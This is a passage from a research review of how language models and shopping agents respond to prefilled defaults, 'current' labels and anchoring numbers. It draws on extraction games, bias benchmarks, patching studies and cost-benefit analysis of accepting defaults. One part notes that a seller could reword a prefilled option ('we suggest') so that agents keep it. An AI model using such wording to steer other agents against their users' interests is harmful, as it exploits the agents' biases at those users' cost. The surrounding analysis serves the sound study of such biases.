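| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.90 | 0.99 | no valid result | no valid result |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

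GPT-5.4's probability of choosing the prefilled number rose from 0.27 to 0.88 when "you can change it if you want" became "you may keep it or choose another", although both sentences mean that a number is already in place and the model may pick a different one. Qwen3.5's probability ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 depending on the wording. Llama 3.3 seemed unaffected by the wording at this number, but when the prefilled number was 18, it gave 18 a probability of at least 0.99 with three of the sentences and 0.00 with "whatever number you prefer".

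That sentence sometimes strengthened the default instead. Compared with the "pre-selected" sentence, it raised the probability of keeping a prefilled 26 from 0.27 to 0.50 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.33 to 0.71 for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano's probability of keeping a prefilled 18 also rose, from 0.73 to 0.96. Its mean net pull in the extraction game rose from 0.43 to 0.74, although the 0.43 is based on only three of the six values. GPT-5.1's probability barely changed at 26 but fell from 0.87 to 0.22 at 18. The "system suggests" sentence had exceptions too. It lowered GPT-5.4's mean net pull in the extraction game from 0.63 to 0.38.

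Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording, rather than the model, is the main determinant of how strongly a default pulls. Their supplementary figures support a weaker claim. In the extraction game, the models' net pull, averaged over the four sentences, ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 to 0.77 for Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The sentences' net pull, averaged over the models, ranged from 0.37 to 0.73, so wording and model mattered about equally. In the contribution game, the averages varied more between models (0 to 0.63) than between sentences (0.14 to 0.40). Gemma 4 had a net pull of zero there with every sentence, although it was among the most responsive models in the extraction game. The researchers' argument that no single score can describe a model's susceptibility is better supported.

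Rewording usually matters less than this. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that paraphrasing prompts hurt benchmark performance less than changing the surface form of the text did. Benchmark questions have correct answers, which may keep a model's response stable when the wording changes. The extraction game has no single correct number, and the four sentences are not pure paraphrases, since a suggestion from "the system" means something different from an invitation to choose freely.

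### Existing preferences and shorter menus

The researchers also tested whether a default pulls harder when it conflicts with what the model would have chosen. For each model, they found which of the prefilled values it gave the highest probability when there was no default. A default at that value was classed as agreeing, and a default at any other value as conflicting. With the "pre-selected" sentence and all 31 numbers available, conflicting defaults had a mean net pull of 0.58 in the extraction game and 0.50 in the contribution game, compared with 0.25 in both games for agreeing defaults.

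Part of this gap is arithmetic. If a model already has a 0.9 probability of choosing 0 tokens, prefilling 0 can add at most 0.1. The definition of agreement causes another problem, because a model's real first choice may be a number that the researchers never prefilled. In the extraction game, prefilling GPT-5.4's agreeing default, 30, produced a net pull of 0.95, so the model must have had a probability of about 0.05 or less of choosing 30 without the prefill. Llama 3.3's agreeing default in the contribution game, 15, had a net pull of 1.00, so the model almost never chose 15 without the prefill. Excluding those two results, the means for agreement fall to about 0.13 and 0.09. Defaults clearly moved models to numbers they would not otherwise have chosen, but this comparison can't show that the conflict made the pull stronger.

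In another version of both games, the models could answer only 0, 15 or 30. Net pull was lower than with 31 options for both agreeing and conflicting defaults. The researchers suggest that a default has less influence because each of the three options already has more in its favor. The ceiling also matters, since each of three options starts with a higher probability than each of 31 and has less room to rise. The prefilled values in the extraction game also had to change, because 11, 18, 23 and 26 were no longer allowed. The distance-based measure could not confirm the effect of conflict or of fewer options.

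A short menu does not protect agents from default effects. In Halimeh and colleagues' grocery shop, each menu had only two products, and agents with reasoning turned off nearly always kept the preselected one. The equivalent of net pull there is only about 0.42 because the agents would have chosen the same product about half the time anyway.

### Default, suggestion or instruction

A prefilled line in a text prompt differs from a default on a web form, where a person who does nothing submits whatever the field contains. In these games, the model had to write a number even to keep 26. "Your extraction this round: 26." can also be read as an order, or as a record of a decision already made. The system prompt makes it more likely to be read as an order, because it told the models that they must abide by the instructions that followed, which ended with the prefilled line. A model that answered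 26 may have been treating the line as an instruction.

No condition included the number as an irrelevant detail. If the researchers had written that 26 people had played earlier, or that this was session 26, they could have measured how much probability a number gains just by appearing in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its own token-probability test of GPT-4.1 also lacked a matching prompt with an irrelevant number. Anchoring and obedience therefore both remain possible explanations, and Montero-Porras and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish between them.

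The four sentences also differ in more than tone. The prompt states the default number once with the "pre-selected" sentence and twice with each of the others. Repetition could therefore explain some of the increase with the "pre-filled" and "system suggests" sentences, but not the decrease with "whatever number you prefer". Permission to choose another number can't fully explain that decrease, because the "system suggests" sentence also invites the model to choose its preferred number, yet its mean in the extraction game was 0.70, compared with 0.42 for "whatever number you prefer". The source of the number may matter more than the freedom to change it, but testing this would require varying one phrase at a time.

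The researchers switched reasoning off in the GPT models, because text that a model generates before its answer would have changed the probabilities they wanted to measure. Reasoning might have weakened the default's pull, but probably not for every model. In the grocery shop, it made GPT-5.4 less likely to keep the default but hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used 30 management decisions to test six biases other than default effects, and found no model whose bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. One of those models, GPT-5.1, generated only about 117 tokens of reasoning per problem however large a budget Kraishan requested, so its result is weak evidence about extended reasoning.

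The models made each choice once, without tools and not on behalf of a user. They had no way to check what the other players had done or what they themselves had lost by following the default.

### People in the extraction game

In *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025), 412 people played nearly the same game in groups of four for ten rounds and earned real money. In the first five rounds, some groups saw "Your extraction this round: 11" and others saw the same label with 23. To change the number, a player clicked a button and picked another from a menu. A control group had to choose a number without a default.

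In the first round, the control group took 14.4 tokens on average. People with a default of 11 took 12.9, which is 44% of the way from the control average to the default, and people with a default of 23 took 19.8, which is 63% of the way. On the same scale, the seven models moved on average 110% of the way to 11, overshooting it, and 59% of the way to 23. Models responded far more strongly than people to the default of 11, which helped the group, and about as strongly to the default of 23, which harmed it. The comparison is loose because the models also read a sentence about the default and had no money at stake. The percentages can also be unstable for a model whose usual answer is already close to the default, because they are calculated by dividing by that small distance.

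The defaults' effect on people faded. The low default reduced extraction for only two or three rounds, while the high one kept it above the control group's level for all five. Once the researchers removed the defaults, all three groups took between 16 and 17 tokens on average. Players saw their earnings and the group's total after every round, so they could learn how the number they took affected their earnings. An agent that fills in a form once, like a player in the first round, has no earlier results to learn from. An agent that repeats the task can learn from earlier results only if its scaffold keeps them in its context.

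People were also poor judges of whether the default had influenced them. *Defaults* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the human study, reports that 161 of the 312 people who saw a default said it had not affected them, but their choices differed from the control group's in the direction of the default.

In *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015) prefilled numbers in a contribution game. The vast majority of people did not adopt these numbers, but their choices still shifted. Net pull would miss much of this effect because it counts only exact matches. Many of the language models, however, put most of their probability on the exact default number.

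### Writing the sentence around a prefilled value

At least two parties write the words around a prefilled value on a real website. The page designer writes the label, and the scaffold developer decides how to turn the form into text for the model. The developer may describe the same ticked box as "selected", "default" or "recommended", and can therefore strengthen or weaken a seller's default without noticing.

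Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce a prefilled value's influence by telling the model it may select whatever it prefers and by not presenting the value as the system's suggestion. However, the permissive sentence had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4-nano, and a result for one sentence may not hold for another. The same sentence could also weaken defaults that protect the user, such as a prefilled spending limit. Developers could instead hide the prefilled value until the agent has made its own choice, which would recreate the condition with no default, but the researchers did not test this as a remedy.

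A seller who wants agents to keep the insurance, by contrast, could try replacing "optional" with "we suggest". When many agents draw on one resource, a single sentence can also influence all of them at once. Four players earn 13.2 each if they all take 11 tokens, but four copies of a model that all follow a prefilled 26 lose 7.8 each.

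## Status quo bias and anchoring in language models

A model may keep a prefilled number because it favours whatever is already in place (status quo bias) or because its answers move towards any number it has just read (anchoring). Psychologists test for these biases separately, and researchers have given both kinds of test to language models. The newest models show little of either bias when the prompt states that the current option or the number was chosen at random.

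### Moving the "current" label

The label-swap test for status quo bias presents a model with the same two options twice, moving the word "current" from one to the other. If the model changes its choice to follow the label, that is status quo bias, whereas choosing the same option both times reflects that option's merits.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, adapted a well-known example from a 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. College A is a very prestigious school on the East Coast with a fair chance of a permanent post. College B is a less prestigious one on the West Coast with a good chance of a permanent post, and both pay well. One group reads that they work at A and could move to B, and another reads the reverse. A control group has offers from both and works at neither. The size of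 the bias is

Status quo effect = P(choose A, when A is current) − P(choose A, when B is current)

If 70% choose A when they already work there and 50% choose it when they work at B, the effect is 20 percentage points. If 70% choose A in both cases, the effect is zero, even though most prefer A. A negative effect means a preference for change.

### What models do with the current option

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a management decision that differed only in the part meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o then filled in the details for 200 scenarios, which produced 30,000 tests. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models. However, Jhang (2026) reports in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that the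 models preferred change on average in the status quo bias tests. Jhang contrasts this with experiments by John Horton and colleagues, in which models preferred the status quo.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reused the 2024 tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The triggers moved the models' answers by an average of −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 points respectively on a scale from 0 to 100. These averages pool status quo bias with anchoring, sunk costs (the pull of money already spent) and neglect of base rates. Opposite effects can cancel out in these averages, so they do not show whether the models favoured the current option.

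Jhang isolated the effect in newer models. The main test used 32 everyday choices between two options, on matters such as software settings, insurance add-ons and subscriptions. Each model estimated the probability that one of the options was better for the person described. Some prompts labelled an option as the current one, others presented it as a prefilled default, and others reported that an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended it. The prompts stated that the label or default was random and that switching cost nothing. The table shows how much the estimate changed, in percentage points, when the label moved from the rival to the option, with 95% intervals.

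| Model | "Current" label | Prefilled default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 (−1.3 to 1.8) | −1.4 (−3.1 to 0.2) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.2) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.9) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 (−7.6 to 5.5) | 1.5 (−3.2 to 6.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 (−9.7 to 6.6) | −0.5 (−8.9 to 6.6) |

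None of Jhang's planned tests confirmed an effect of either label. For the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, the intervals also make a shift as large as 5 points unlikely. Jhang had chosen 5 points in advance as the smallest shift that would matter. The answers of the two open-weight models varied too much to tell whether the labels had an effect of that size. The adviser's recommendation shifted every model's answers by more than 5 points.

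These results look hard to reconcile with Halimeh and colleagues' grocery shop, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the preselected product at least 90% of the time. However, the studies used different models and tasks. Nobody told the shopping agents that the preselection was random, so they could have treated it as a recommendation. Jhang also asked for a judgment, whereas the shop required an action. An agent that rates two cartons of milk as equally good still has to buy one, and keeping the preselected carton takes no click. A default can therefore determine what an agent does without changing how it rates the options. Telling shopping agents that the preselection was random would help separate these explanations.

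### Showing a bias and imitating one

Some of the most human-like results come from studies that asked models to imitate people. Pilli and Nallur had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then make a decision about college jobs, a road-safety budget or an investment. In the chat, some people answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to keep track of facts that depended on one another, such as the fees and ratings of four musicians. The researchers then gave models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 each person's demographic details and chat transcript, and had them respond as that person. The models closely reproduced the human biases.

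A companion study, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), covered six decisions and 1,648 people. The more demanding conversation strengthened some of the human biases, and the models' predictions also reproduced this effect. GPT-4 models matched people better than GPT-5 did.

A model that accurately predicts biased people's choices has to include their bias in its predictions. It could correctly predict that most people at College A and most people at College B will stay where they are, and still recommend the same college to everyone. The GPT-4 models' closer match to human choices makes them better at predicting these decisions, but it does not show that they are more biased than GPT-5 when they choose for a user.

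The same distinction may explain part of the disagreement over direction, since Horton and colleagues used models as simulated economic agents. It also matters when a system prompt tells an agent to choose as its user would, because an agent imitating the user may reproduce their biases along with their tastes.

### Measuring anchoring

In the standard anchoring experiment, people see a high or low number that should not matter and then make an estimate. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie et al., 2025) tested two versions on 11 models, using 100 questions mostly written by the model DeepSeek-R1 and checked by people. In the comparison version, the model first answers whether, for example, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number. In the unrelated version, the model might read that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then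 estimate the weight of a pelican.

For comparison questions, the researchers used an index from research on people:

Anchoring index = |(median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)|

Suppose the anchors are 500 and 2,500 fjords, and the median estimates that follow are 900 and 1,700. The estimates differ by 800 and the anchors by 2,000, so the index is 800/2,000, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

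The researchers counted a comparison question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For unrelated numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change in the answer of more than 20%. All 11 models showed anchoring by these criteria on some questions, from 22% for the least affected model to 61% for the most affected. The table shows five of the models.

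| Model | Comparison questions | Unrelated numbers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking mode | 33% | 5% | 22% |

Neither measure distinguishes estimates that move towards the anchor from those that move away. The index takes an absolute value, and the measure for unrelated numbers counts any change in the answer. Some of these questions may therefore show unstable answers rather than a pull towards the anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tracked direction in six small, older models and found that answers mostly shifted towards the anchor, with a median shift of about 7 percentage points. The classic human result is 20 points, but it comes from a single question, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

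The larger models in the table were much less affected by unrelated numbers than by comparison questions. One reason may be that a comparison question sounds like a hint. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords presumably picked that number for a reason, and a listener who doesn't know the answer can sensibly move their estimate towards it.

Jhang presented models with the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. The models mostly ignored the number when it was described as random and gave it real weight when it was attributed to the reliable source. The anchors were 1.5 times too high or too low, and Jhang computed the anchoring index on a logarithmic scale. With random numbers, the index was −0.03 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 0.04 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low reasoning effort.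 With the same numbers from the "reliable" source, it rose to about 0.43, 0.49 and 0.22, respectively.

The questions were also fairly easy for the models. In a trial run, most of the unanchored estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed that they already knew the answer, in which case an anchor has little effect. An agent guessing a fair price for a used bicycle doesn't already know the answer, so an anchor could affect its guess more.

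### Attempts to reduce anchoring

Huang, Bie and colleagues tried six remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of all questions on which each model was still anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% |
| Prompt to think carefully | 37% | 43% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 51% | 40% |
| Extra turn to refine the answer | 38% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations | 33% | 37% |
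| Contrasting early and final layers when choosing words | 38–39% | 38–40% |
| Setting a standard before answering | 25% | 41% |

Most of the remedies did little or made anchoring worse. Only the last one, telling the model to work out a standard for judging the question before answering, greatly reduced anchoring, and only in Llama. On comparison questions, it halved anchoring in Llama, from 38% to 19%, and reduced it from 43% to 35% in Qwen. With unrelated numbers, however, the share of anchored questions rose from 29% to 33% in Llama and from 35% to 50% in Qwen.

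The two reasoning models had the lowest overall shares, but the evidence that reasoning caused this is modest. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, came close to them and did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on unrelated numbers. In Jhang's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the index for the "reliable" but wrong number was about 0.22 at low reasoning effort and 0.01 at high effort, although both figures are highly uncertain. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models in simulated price negotiations. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun, by contrast, found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the number.

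Asking for several estimates doesn't reliably help either. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b, and neither change was statistically clear. In *CogBias*, prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4% on the tests that include anchoring and status quo bias, but such prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list.

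*CogBias* also used activation steering, which alters a model's internal state. It compared a model's internal values under prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with its values under prompts that discouraged it, and used the difference to push the model away from the shortcut. This reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. In Qwen, steering against judgment biases also lowered scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 points. The two kinds of prompt contained different advice, so the difference in internal values may partly reflect the advice itself.

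### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a model carry an effect. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations, the internal values it computes at each layer and word. The researcher then runs the model on a corrupted prompt, which produces a different answer, and repeats that run with one activation replaced by the saved clean one. If the answer moves back towards the clean answer, that part of the model carries some of the effect. Repeating this across layers and words produces a map of where the model carries the effect.

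Huang, Bie and colleagues examined which words mattered at which layers when Llama 3.1 8B processed ten anchored questions. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and no more than the words naming the subject of the question. The researchers therefore call anchoring shallow.

Attribution patching estimates the same effects without a separate run for each part. It uses the gradient, which gives the change in a chosen score for a small change in each activation:

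Estimated effect = (activation with the anchor − activation without it) × gradient

If an activation rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and its gradient is −3, the estimated effect on the score is −0.6. One gradient calculation covers the whole model, but the estimate can be wrong when the score does not change in proportion to the activation. A refined version averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

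In June 2026, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, applied attribution patching to two versions each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, one before and one after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and put a slot-machine sentence in front. In the control prompt, a string of X's replaced the slot machine's number. Their score was

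m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor answer)

where a logit is the raw number that the model converts into a probability. The anchor lowered m on average in every model. It also moved the models' expected answers in the anchor's direction, by as much as a fifth of the range of options for instruction-tuned Qwen with a high anchor.

The researchers then ranked the model's components and the connections between them. To check each ranking, they kept the top-ranked parts at their values from the control run and set everything else to its values from the anchored run. A result of 1 would mean that the selected parts fully restored the control score. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the results were 0.92 to 0.97 for connections and 0.60 to 0.71 for components. The effect therefore seems to depend on particular connections rather than on a few biased components.

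High and low anchors acted through much the same routes, sharing about two thirds of the top 5% of connections, and the routes found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Llama's routes began mostly in earlier layers, which fits the shallow account, while Qwen's began in the middle and later ones. Instruction tuning also changed which connections mattered most. In one comparison on untuned Qwen, the model's own top 5% of connections restored 92% of its control score, but the top 5% from the tuned version restored only 29%. A developer who suppresses anchoring in one version of a model would need to check again after further training.

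A model's confidence also affects how far an anchor moves it. *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman, 2026), which Owusu and colleagues cite, found that models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. One possible reason is that the same shift in logits changes the probabilities less when a model is confident. Suppose only two answers are possible and an anchor lowers m, the correct answer's logit minus the other's, by 1. A confident model with m = 4 goes from a 98% to a 95% chance of giving the correct answer. An unsure model with m = 0.5 goes from 62% to 38%, so its preferred answer changes.

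### Telling an anchor from a default in an agent

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires. The models answered questions about facts or imagined decisions, without tools, and their answers had no consequences. The simulated price negotiations come closest to an agent at work, because the model's offers depend on what the other side has just proposed. The internal studies used small models, and the results from Owusu and colleagues also depend on the question format. With nine options, instruction-tuned Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions, compared with 2% with two options.

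Anchoring matters most for agents that have to produce a number, such as a bid, a budget or a tip. It can't easily explain why agents kept preselected groceries, since choosing between two brands of coffee involves no estimate.

A researcher could use a charity's donation form to separate anchoring from the default effect of a prefilled amount. Suppose a user asks an agent to give "a reasonable amount", and the agent gives about €20 when the field is empty. The researcher then leaves the field empty but puts an irrelevant 50 elsewhere on the page, such as in a form number. If donations rise to €30 or €35, the agent is anchoring on the number, because no amount was preselected. In another condition, the researcher prefills the field with €50. If donations of exactly €50 become common only in this condition, the agent is keeping the default.

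## Why models follow defaults

An agent might leave the airline's insurance box ticked for any of four reasons. It may be imitating people, who mostly keep defaults and whose writing it learned from. It may treat the tick as a request, because its training rewarded following instructions in the text it is given. It may take the tick as evidence that the insurance is worth having. Or it may be saving the tokens, steps or money that a comparison would require. The remedy depends on the reason. Disclosing who set the default helps if the agent treats defaults as evidence, while making comparisons easier helps if it is saving effort.

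Two of these reasons, inference and saved effort, have close parallels in people, who read a default as an implied recommendation and keep it to avoid the trouble of filling in a form. People also treat the default as a reference point and are reluctant to give up what they have. This has no direct counterpart in models, which own nothing to lose, although a model could imitate that reluctance. Compliance is specific to models, which are trained to follow instructions in a way that shoppers are not.

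The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true. More than one may be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Model knows the default is random | Keeping the default saves no work | Model has had no instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Follows it | Follows it | Already follows it |
| Training to comply | Follows it | Follows it | Rarely follows it |
| Sensible inference | Ignores it | Follows it if it is informative | No clear prediction |
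| Saved effort | Follows it if looking costs too much | Ignores it | No clear prediction |

### Imitating people

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B copy human choices they read about. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that both were worth exactly the same but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and a sure amount in one currency. When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of the runs followed the human preference, taking the sure amount if it was in the popular currency and the lottery if it was not. When the sure amount was 5, half of what the lottery paid, 17.0% of the runs followed the human preference.

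Favouring Tenits could be sensible, since people might have an unstated reason to like them. A second experiment instead reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which doesn't suggest such a reason, because anyone who valued the two equally would also choose the 12 Tenits. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In every run, GPT-4o's written answer treated the report as evidence that people prefer Tenits.

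In the next experiment, the models read about a fictitious study of coin-toss gambles and were then offered the same gambles. In one version the study's participants were loss-averse, meaning that they gave losses more weight than equal gains, and in the other they sought out gains. Qwen gave losses about 1.74 times the weight of gains after reading about loss-averse people, compared with about 0.94 times after reading about gain-seekers. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but less far. The size of the study, 10,583 participants or 43, made no difference, although the smaller sample is much weaker evidence about people in general.

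Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts of real papers that describe loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's weight on losses was 1.09 with no abstract and 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion. This result is weaker evidence of imitation, because they instructed the model to answer using only the information provided, and following that instruction would also have raised the weight.

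GPT-4o copied less when it had to answer for all the gambles at once. The reported behaviour then changed its answers only for gambles where the possible loss equalled the possible gain, so copying cost nothing.

All of these experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt. They show that models copy choices they have just read about, but they don't show that models learned to keep defaults from their training text. Simple imitation also doesn't explain the basket game results well. A model that always gave the most common human answer would accept every offered basket, as four models did, but it would also refuse early suggestions. Most people turned those suggestions down, while Claude 3 Haiku nearly always took them.

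### Training to comply

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model on instructions paired with good responses, and often on people's ratings of its answers. If compliance explains default effects, those effects should be weak in base models and grow with fine-tuning.

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models for three biases, none involving defaults, before and after fine-tuning. One was the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but switch to the $3,000 when the chances rise to 80% and 100%, although the ratio between the chances is the same. The bias score is the share of answers that choose a prize when it is certain, minus the share that choose the same prize when it is not. The score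 was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for a version tuned on instructions and 0.67 for one also trained on human feedback. After fine-tuning, it rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral 7B and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5.

Belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, also rose in all three families. The decoy effect, in which an inferior third product makes one of the others look better, rose in some cases and fell in others. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers scored the tuned models by what they wrote, but scored the base models by the likelihood of each possible answer, since these tended to reply with more questions.

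Two years later, three of the same researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They took two base models that normally receive different instruction data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own data and on the other's. They used three random seeds per combination and measured 32 biases in the resulting 12 models. They then checked whether the models resembled one another more when they shared a base model or instruction data.

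The researchers' main measure, the silhouette score, is 1 when groups are tight and far apart and about 0 when the grouping doesn't separate the models. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, although 0.104 is a low score. They found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other teams had fine-tuned.

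Status quo bias is the most relevant to defaults of the 32 biases, but the study provides very little evidence about it. Three copies of OLMo were trained on the same instruction data with different random seeds. Two strongly preferred change (scores of −0.53 and −0.44) and the third preferred the current option (0.27), so chance in training could decide the direction of the bias.

Both conclusions may hold for biases in general. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training. What it calls "deep bias" stayed close to its pretrained level, while "shallow bias" kept growing. Total bias rose from 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 46.2% after training on preferences and 51.5% after a final reinforcement learning stage. Pretraining would then account for much of a model's pattern of biases, and each later stage would add to it.

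*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) provides the closest evidence on defaults. It tested prompts containing cues that favoured a particular answer. Tuned models switched to the favoured answer, while base models other than Qwen2.5 7B almost never did, as expected if compliance were the cause. However, only one of the seven cues, an answer the user suggested outright, resembled an instruction, and base and tuned models also differed on other cues. Fine-tuning may make models rely more on everything in their context, in which case compliance would be only part of the cause.

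Models could also learn to imitate human biases from human feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes how the biases of people who rate answers enter the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. If raters prefer answers that leave defaults alone, the model learns to leave them alone. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists both human text and biased raters among the causes of bias. An increase in default-following during fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that compliance is the cause.

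### When accepting a default is right

Both explanations so far treat following a default as a habit, but it can also be a good decision. Suppose a user asks an agent to choose one of five phone plans. One plan is worth €30 to the user and the others are worth €20 each, but the agent can't tell which is best without comparing all five, which costs €5. Someone has preselected a plan, and defaults from this source are the best plan 60% of the time. Accepting the default is then worth €26 on average, while comparing the plans is worth €25 after subtracting the €5 cost.

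Accepting is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = €26 on average. Comparing always finds the best plan, but after the €5 it leaves only €25. The agent should accept, even though it will end up with the wrong plan four times in ten. In general,

Accept when (1 − p) × g < C

where p is the chance that the default is the best option, g is how much more the best option is worth than the others, and C is the cost of comparing. Here the expected gain from comparing is 0.4 × 10 = €4, which is less than €5. If comparing cost €3, the agent should compare.

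Whether a default is a good choice for the user depends on who set it. For example, a seller might preselect whichever plan earns the most commission, and that plan might be the best one for the user only 5% of the time.

| Who set the default | Chance it is best | Accept it | Pick another plan unseen | Compare all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser on the user's side | 60% | €26.00 | €21.00 | €25.00 |
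| A random draw | 20% | €22.00 | €22.00 | €25.00 |
| A seller with opposed interests | 5% | €20.50 | €22.38 | €25.00 |

When the seller sets the default, comparing the plans is worth the money, and even picking one of the other four without comparing them is better than accepting the default. If comparing cost €8, picking blindly from those four would be the best choice.

An agent often can't tell who set the default. If comparing plans costs €5, accepting the default is better only if it has more than a 50% chance of being the best plan. That chance is 60% if the adviser set the default and 5% if the seller did. If no one else could have set it, the agent needs to be at least 82% sure that it was the adviser, because 0.82 × 60% + 0.18 × 5% is about 50%.

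The agent may also be able to inspect plans one at a time. *Paying to Know* (2026), on markets where shopping agents buy product data, describes an agent that buys the most cost-effective piece of information first and stops when the next piece is worth less than its price, or less than the cost of bothering a human. Suppose that inspecting a plan costs €1 and the agent would recognise the €30 plan on sight. It should inspect the adviser's default first, since it can stop there 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases it needs 2.25 more inspections on average. The overall average is therefore 1.9 inspections, which leaves €28.10 of the €30. Accepting the default without inspecting it is better only if each inspection costs more than about €2.10.

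The basket game resembles the adviser's row because the rule for choosing the default favoured the player, so an agent that made sensible inferences would often accept it. Inference explains less of the extraction game, where nothing in the prompt suggested that whoever chose the prefilled number knew what was good for the player. Montero-Porras and colleagues found that the number's average pull across models was strongest at 18, the number from which no player gains by moving alone. A model could reasonably give more credit to a number that makes strategic sense, but the average pull was positive for all six prefilled numbers, including 30, which destroys the resource if everyone takes it.

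### Saving effort

A model doesn't get tired, but inspecting products can still cost it something. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where a model has to request each product detail separately. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes one experiment in which eight models chose between coffee products. Each request for a detail was either free or cost a simulated $10. The user either asked for the lowest price per weight or gave a vaguer goal. The table shows how often the models chose the lowest unit price.

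| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

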